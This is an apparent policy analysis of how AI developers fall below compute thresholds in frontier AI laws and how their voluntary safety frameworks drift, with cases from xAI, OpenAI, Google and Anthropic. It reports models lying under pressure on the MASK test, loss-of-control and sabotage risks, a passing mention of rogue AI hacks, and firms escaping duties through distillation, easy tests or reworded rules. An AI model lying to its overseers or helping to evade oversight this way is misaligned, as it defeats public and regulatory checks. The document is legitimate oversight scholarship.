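**Inference-time compute.** Inference means running a finished model. The 200-billion-parameter student uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 4 × 10^16 to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one cannot, but neither adds to training compute. Tools can also improve a model without further training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes a Claude model a much better programmer by giving it access to external tools and databases.

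**Algorithmic progress** lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. With *g* = 3, chosen only for illustration, it takes 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The compute required falls tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years, which is 2.1 years for *g* = 3 and 1.3 years for *g* = 6.

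A drafter also cannot assume that the pace will stay steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. We cannot tell from that trend alone how much of the change came from better methods and how much from larger training runs, but either would upset a fixed schedule for lowering a threshold.

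### Which duties would lapse

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. This shows how far the link has weakened. Whether a law covers those models depends on what the law counts and what each duty attaches to.

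SB 53 uses the 10^26 figure. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Counting the later stages does not bring these Claude models back under the law, because Anthropic's figure already includes those stages, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Orrick's description does not mention a teacher's compute, so a distilled student probably counts as a small model, unless a court treats distillation as a material modification of the teacher.

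The duty to publish a transparency report lapses most clearly. The National Law Review explains that a developer must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified "frontier model", meaning one above the threshold. Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold. The company in the distillation example could keep its teacher model in-house, sell the student, and not have to publish a report on either.

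The duty to have a safety framework, by contrast, attaches to the developer. Anyone who has trained even one model above the threshold, or has begun to, is a frontier developer, and one with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, and a reply to backslashN's post pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold. If so, Anthropic still needs a framework. However, according to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover assessing risks before the company deploys "a frontier model" or uses one extensively inside the company. A capable model below the threshold could therefore fall outside the company's required framework. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would need neither document.

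The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside California's definition but still be subject to the extra European duties. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to Epoch AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois too, and a drafter would have to check each of those in the same way.

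The threshold's role in the Hugging Face break-in is less clear. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 line had left the incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That reporting threshold could concern the seriousness of the incident rather than compute, in which case a lower compute line would not have helped.

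### Outrun or avoided

A firm has outrun a threshold if it would have trained the same model without the law, and has avoided it if the threshold changed what the firm did. Both are literal compliance and leave the public facing the same danger, but only avoidance is creative compliance. Updating the threshold can fix the first problem, but a firm that is avoiding the threshold will respond to the new number too.

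The technique alone rarely shows whether a developer was trying to avoid a compute threshold. Developers distil models mainly because small ones are faster and cheaper to run, and they would do so even if no law regulated compute. Better evidence of avoidance would be models bunched just under the threshold, as firms bunched in He's simulation, or a training run split between two companies for no technical reason.

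Anthropic's case looks like outrunning. Many of its models used considerably less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a firm aiming to land just under the threshold would have no reason to do that. 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25, and that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar move by OpenAI, which asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. But public positions are weak evidence, and because most laboratories keep their training compute secret, outsiders cannot check whether models bunch just below the threshold.

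Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold ten times lower restores the original coverage for about two years.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Compute still has advantages that are hard to replace. Epoch AI points out that developers roughly allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. The most capable models will probably still come from the biggest spenders. The state's criteria for reviewing the definitions, set out in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, favour the same qualities: developers should know early whether the law covers them, the answer should be simple to reach, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities makes it hard for developers to know early, since nobody knows exactly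 what a model can do before training it.

Other single numbers also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. According to the oaoage summary, Anthropic also objected that developers can shift the figure by changing the training mix or evaluation format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

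So the defence holds if the threshold only selects models for a closer look. A low threshold then does little harm, because a harmless model above it faces only a brief check. The defence is much weaker when the threshold also determines whether any safety duty applies, since a dangerous model below it gets no check. The EU partly avoids this problem because officials can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, though Yew and colleagues warn that developers may then pick benchmarks that suit them.

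A filter also needs someone with the power to adjust it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by letting a state agency set a separate compute threshold for models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

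An obligation could also cover companies instead of models. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A test of total spending would therefore catch a company that a test of single training runs might miss.

### The list for the made-up rule

In the table, "practised" means that firms already do this for ordinary commercial reasons, so the label is not evidence that they do it to escape a law.

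| Term in the rule | What the firm changes | Why the danger remains | Type of route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with revenue above $500 million | A smaller partner trains and releases the model | The model is the same | Leaving the scope | Predicted for AI; orphan subsidiaries are a precedent |
| More than 10^26 operations | It distils a small model from a large one | The student keeps much of the teacher's ability | Leaving the scope; in the EU, a lighter category | Practised |
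| More than 10^26 operations | It moves effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning | Capability rises faster than the count | As above | Practised |
| More than 10^26 operations | It adds tools or lets the model reason for longer | The finished system can do more than the bare model | As above | Practised |
| More than 10^26 operations | It uses better algorithms | The same capability takes less compute | As above | Outrun, on Anthropic's figures |
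| Release | It uses the model internally or offers a "limited preview" | The model can still act or give dangerous help | Leaving the scope | Preview predicted; the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing |
| Published safety assessment | It chooses easy tests | Nobody learns what the model can do | Empty performance of the duty | Predicted |
| Solely for research | It keeps the label while results pass into products | Customers get the same technology | Entering an exemption | Predicted for AI models |

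## How to check a company's voluntary commitments for drift

Most rows in that table are predictions. For promises that companies have already made, an outsider can look at what the companies did. The raw materials are the version of the promise in force on the day, the company's account of the release, and its reply to critics. Five checks cover most of the ground, in rough order of effort:

1. Compare the wording of the promise with the company's conduct.
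2. If a term was unclear, find out who interpreted it and when.
3. See which category the company put the product in.
4. Look for test scores just inside a limit.
5. Compare successive versions of the document.

Much of the evidence on xAI, OpenAI and Google comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies. The group looks for violations, so its interpretations may be biased toward finding them, but the article also includes each company's reply.

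### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. It contained an unusually clear promise: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This test establishes what a model treats as true and then puts it under pressure to say something else. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

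xAI replied that the limit did not apply, because it had designed the model for coding. As Gallagher describes the limit, it had no exception for coding models. The exception does not fit the purpose of the limit either. The danger behind it is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, and that danger is arguably greater in an agent that carries out tasks than in a chatbot. xAI could fairly have argued that a test of lying in conversation reveals little about a coding tool. But that would be a reason to write a better test for coding tools before releasing one.

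Before calling this a breach, a checker should find out what the 71.9% figure measures. If it were the rate of honest answers, the model would have lied at most 28.1% of the time and passed easily. That is unlikely, because xAI replied that the test did not apply, which it would not have needed to say if its model had passed.

The same question arises for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" and also says it is just below the limit. Those descriptions conflict because the limit is on lying, and a model that is honest 49% of the time could be lying in up to 51% of its answers. The figure makes sense as a rate of lying, which puts the model one percentage point below the limit.

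One such score is weak evidence of gaming. If a test has 1,000 questions and a model lies on 49% of them, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the same model could easily have scored 51% by chance. The evidence would be much stronger if several models scored between 46% and 50%, as firms clustered near the threshold in He's simulation, or if xAI had changed the test conditions after a higher score. xAI could address the suspicion by publishing the scores of the versions it tested but did not release.

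The limit itself deserves at least as much attention as the one-point gap. A model can lie in nearly half its answers under pressure and still comply with the promise, so it is hard to see what danger the promise rules out.

### OpenAI's unclear clause

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

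In its defence, OpenAI said the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to evaluate. The AI policy writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own initiative. But OpenAI wrote the clause, interpreted it when a release depended on the answer, and chose the reading that required less of it. The extra condition also makes the promise nearly meaningless, because a duty that begins only when a model shows an ability nobody can reliably test for may never begin. A cautious company would have assumed the model had the ability until it could show otherwise.

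The banks that classed revocable allowances as fixed pay also relied on their own interpretation, until the European Banking Authority overruled them. No independent body can settle such a dispute before an AI company releases a model. An outsider can ask OpenAI for any document from before the release that shows it understood the clause this way. An internal memo from the previous year would be good evidence of an honest reading. If OpenAI has no such document, outsiders have only its word for what it originally meant.

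### Google's familiar model

Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises safety evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google said further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (a document describing a model and its tests). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, so users had been using an unannounced new frontier model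 for seven days.

That inference is plausible, but the jump in score does not prove that Google had changed the underlying model, because the same model can score much higher when it has longer to reason. The checker does not need to know whether the model changed, because Google's promise depends on performance, and the score had risen to 2.7 times its earlier level. Google could still argue that a new mode is not a "model update", but this would let it avoid the promise by choosing what to call each release.

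Google's second answer is a better defence than its first. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. If Google ran them before launch, it may have kept its word. But outsiders cannot judge the evaluations without seeing them, and Google's first answer suggested that it did not need to run any.

Comparing the label a company uses for safety purposes with the one it uses elsewhere helps reveal drift. Chrysler's small vehicle counted as a car at the port and as a truck afterwards. An AI company would do something similar if it advertised an update as a leap in ability but treated it as a minor change under its safety framework.

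### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an unusually full public record. The original version grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safeguards for the relevant level. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment by Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger that contains this wording. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed the same logic. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place.

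The promise always had an exception, and it grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

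The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on a comparison of the texts. The last column is a judgement about whether each version required more or less of the company.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extends the testing interval from three months to six; replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; widens the exception | Mostly looser |
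| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause promise; turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry; adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting |
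| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons: a model must be able to replace scarce experts, but the weapon need only match Covid-19 in harm, where before it had to go far beyond it | Mixed |
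| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; shows fully unredacted reports to at least 200 staff instead of all regular-clearance staff; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Some of the loosening followed directly from a missed standard. Anthropic's (2026) log of the policy lists several lapses from the first year. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the new version doubled the interval between rounds. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, and the new version dropped the figure for that margin. Anthropic volunteered these lapses, judged the risk minimal and gave sensible reasons for the changes, including that rushing makes tests worse. Even so, a checker should list such changes separately, because a company that rewrites every rule it breaks will always appear compliant.

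A revision can also settle an old ambiguity, as version 2.2 did. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others had a lower standard in mind. Version 2.2 adopted the lower standard in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the dangers in question did not depend on theft by the few employees capable of it.

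### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes its largest change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every company should do. It kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers to the second, saying it could not commit to that alone.

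Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy states that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", so the company was giving up the promise based on a forecast.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the main reason was instead that the old design had flaws. He thinks such policies were supposed to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that a pause was never a core goal. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But the next level seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant capabilities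 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years.

This affected how the company judged its own models. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But in terms of the earlier inequality, avoiding the duty had become enormously valuable, and the easiest way to avoid it was to judge that a model lacked the relevant capabilities, which would have required no lawyer or partner company.

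Anthropic's log shows how much had come to depend on such judgements. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later, in version 3.0.

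That timing is the strongest evidence of drift in the policy's history. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. Version 3.0 then required broader Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic therefore kept some of the work but dropped the requirement to show that the risk was acceptable.

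Karnofsky also argues that when the people who must carry out a requirement think it unreasonable, they may try hard to meet its letter and neglect its spirit. A commitment that is too demanding can therefore cause literal compliance. His evidence comes from inside one company that wanted more freedom, but it matches what McBarnet and Whelan's motive-based explanation predicts.

### The critics

Few of the critics Mowshowitz quotes wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise merely because the company had made it. Oliver Habryka, one of the harshest, called the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He complained that the company had benefited from a promise it would not keep. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comment mentioned earlier, Hubinger had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were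 "very clear".

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Both accounts can be true, because the wording allowed revision while employees gave outsiders good reason to expect that the pause would hold. A drift check therefore needs to record how a company describes its promise as well as the promise itself.

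Mowshowitz also disputes that the old version's exception made the new version a natural extension of it. The exception applied when a rival had crossed a threshold first, or was about to, and Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross a threshold before anyone else does. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal. They say Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

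They still ended up more favourable than they began. None of Anthropic's existing safeguards became weaker, and the Risk Reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. They argue that if Anthropic was never going to pause, it was better to admit this than to keep the promise and find a reason not to honour it. They also point to commitments that Anthropic could have made alone with little burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

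Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is an example of drift, but not a good example of literal compliance, because Anthropic changed the wording instead of reinterpreting it. Anthropic can now release a model whose risks it considers high and still follow its policy to the letter. If its case for release rests largely on rivals being just as dangerous, it must explain this in a Risk Report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it doesn't have to stop.

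### The decisions of November 2026

The AI research threshold kept changing after February. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research.

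In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Version 3.4 also stopped counting cases where AI tools double the pace of research but other factors halve it, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Still, the change made the threshold harder to meet when the company was close to meeting it.

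Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it emerged in the autumn that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied 1.97. Like xAI's 49%, that was just inside the limit. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the limit by mid-July.

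On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A company aiming only for literal compliance would have waited for proof, especially as its own wording let it argue that the evidence was uncertain. Zinner points out that by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

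This looks like what Karnofsky hoped for. Once reaching a threshold no longer risked forcing a pause, Anthropic became readier to say that it had reached one. But the admission also had weaker consequences. The policy's response includes ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, tests of whether models have bad goals, and outside review, but it requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if its competitors can make strong safety arguments. Other pressures may have mattered too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had appeared five days earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows.

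Outsiders can't fully check the decision. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that, in the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects. When a company's expectations are enough to meet a threshold, the company can act early, but the timing depends on forecasts that others cannot see.

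On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment first, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

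Few had expected this. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the original prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. In April he had promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost. It is debatable whether six weeks is enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the essay but calls for companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

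The delay counts against the simplest explanation, that Anthropic dropped its pause promise because it would never accept the drawbacks of a pause. But a company that does more than its commitment requires can stop whenever it likes, and Amodei gives no test in the passage that the new model's security or alignment must pass before training begins. If Anthropic starts in January, outsiders will know that it waited, but not whether it reached the higher standard it was waiting for.

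### What a count of kept promises misses

Counting published frameworks is faster than reading every company's documents this closely, but a count would score xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

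A finer method would split each framework into separate promises, look for public evidence that the company had kept each one, and report a percentage. This would catch the Grok Code Fast 1 case but miss most of the other problems in this section, and it can reward drift. Suppose a company keeps eight of its ten promises and scores 80%. If the next version of its framework deletes the two it broke, the company scores 100% without changing its conduct. Scoring it against the earlier version as well would still give 80%.

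Percentages also give easy and hard promises equal weight. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, includes both. In April 2026, Anthropic reported meeting a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which required only that the projects begin. Another goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. The second goal is far closer to a real safety effect, but both would count equally. Anthropic also judged both results itself, and a careful scorer would ask how it tested the chemical weapons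 filters.

A useful score would therefore record who verified each promise, how much safety depends on it, and whether the company has weakened it since. The total would be harder to compare across companies, but that seems acceptable because two companies with the same percentage may have promised very different things.

### The White House accord

The newest commitments will need the same checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six companies, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight for the companies' most advanced models, which press accounts describe as internal controls, internal audits, external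 audits and board scrutiny. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord also advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded outside evaluators.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later.

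Unlike most promises in company frameworks, these concern who oversees a company's work, so a company cannot escape them simply by renaming a model or training it with less compute. Their weak point is the standard that auditors apply. If each company writes its own controls, an auditor can truthfully report that the company followed them, however little they require. Gallagher makes this objection to auditing in general, citing the thinner document that Anthropic wrote separately for legal compliance.

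Anyone planning to check the accord for drift should save its text now, along with each company's first description of its controls, auditors and board procedures. Without these records, nobody will be able to tell in 2028 whether a company has kept its promise or rewritten it.

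## How to check a law that enforces frameworks companies write themselves

Unlike the accord, which is not binding, California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to follow frameworks that they largely write themselves. Finding out what such a law achieves therefore requires reading the statute to see what it leaves to the company, and then the company's framework to see how the company used that freedom.

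### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the whole Act. In the opening findings, the legislature says it aims for "more transparency" and adds that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. The Act is meant to help officials and the public learn how dangerous the most capable models are, and what their developers are doing about it, early enough to respond. The legislature did not set out to stop dangerous releases directly, so it would be unfair to fault the Act for not doing so.

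Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those above both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers above only the compute threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the Act sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to publish or report.

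A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The word "approaches" requires very little. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the final bill, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, so a company could apparently cover outside assessment by writing that it does not use any.

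Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, listing basic facts such as supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The definition of "deploy" covers the unfiltered "limited preview" imagined earlier, because it includes giving a model to any third party for use, whatever the company calls the arrangement. But it excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so the company might call its preview a test instead.

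A large developer must comply with the framework it has published. A separate clause bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

The Act also requires two kinds of confidential report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer must also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The Act allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries.

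A company can strengthen or weaken its framework at any time without approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both when it dropped its pause promise, so the change would have been lawful even if the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had been its legal framework. The rule does prevent companies from weakening their frameworks silently, and it gives outsiders the dated versions they need to check for drift.

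Three less prominent clauses also matter to anyone looking for escape routes:

- The Act gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer helps to write its own contracts, so this is a possible way out, though there is no sign that anyone has used it.
- Courts must interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which should make narrow readings of its wording harder to defend.
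- The whistleblower protections have no compute threshold for the model concerned. An Anthropic employee who works on these risks could warn the Attorney General about a dangerous Claude model that falls below the 10^26 threshold.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) had all enacted laws by October 2026, according to AEI, and all three laws center on published frameworks and incident reports. New York's bill was initially stricter than California's. When San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* compared the two in autumn 2025, New York's still required companies to report incidents that merely had the potential to cause serious harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that the three enacted laws define a reportable incident identically.

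New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office announced that companies would have 72 hours, that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee them, and that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

A federal law could displace state laws that enforce companies' own safety frameworks. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal framework requirement to replace them.

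The EU leaves less of the content to the company. METR's *Safety & Security Framework* (2025) is a model framework based on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four main risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers of capability, describes the safeguards required at each tier, explains how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and estimates when it may reach the higher tiers. The company still fills in the details, but readers could see if it left out the safeguards for a tier.

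Companies that have not signed the Code still have duties under the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

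### Why a thinner document is safer

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving the promise out. Suppose a company makes 20 promises that outsiders can check and, despite real effort, has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. If the lapses are independent, the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, compared with 23% if it makes only five promises. Even a well-meaning lawyer could therefore recommend the shorter list. Under a detailed legal framework, even Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its evaluations could have counted as a violation.

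When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed to its RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. It then wrote a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. In its announcement, Anthropic called the RSP "our voluntary safety policy" and said it would reflect what the company thought best, even where that went beyond the law. The table compares the new document with the RSP in force that month.

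| Clause | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Formal thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| Capability levels | Tiers | Thresholds linked to safety levels |
| Safeguards | Describes an "approach to mitigations"; Gallagher finds none that bind at a given tier | Stronger safeguards must be in place before deployment past a threshold |
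| If safeguards fall short | Nothing binding, on Gallagher's reading | Delay or pause, with an exception |
| Changes | Anthropic must publish and justify them within 30 days | Anthropic decides |

The legal document covers more kinds of risk but commits Anthropic to less once a risk appears. Anthropic has a respectable reason for keeping two documents. Companies would make fewer ambitious promises if all of them became legally binding, and a separate voluntary policy leaves room for promises that nobody is sure they can keep. In December, Anthropic announced that the law would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". Two months later, it removed the most ambitious one, its promise to pause. Anthropic did this openly, so the announcement was accurate, but the law never enforced that promise.

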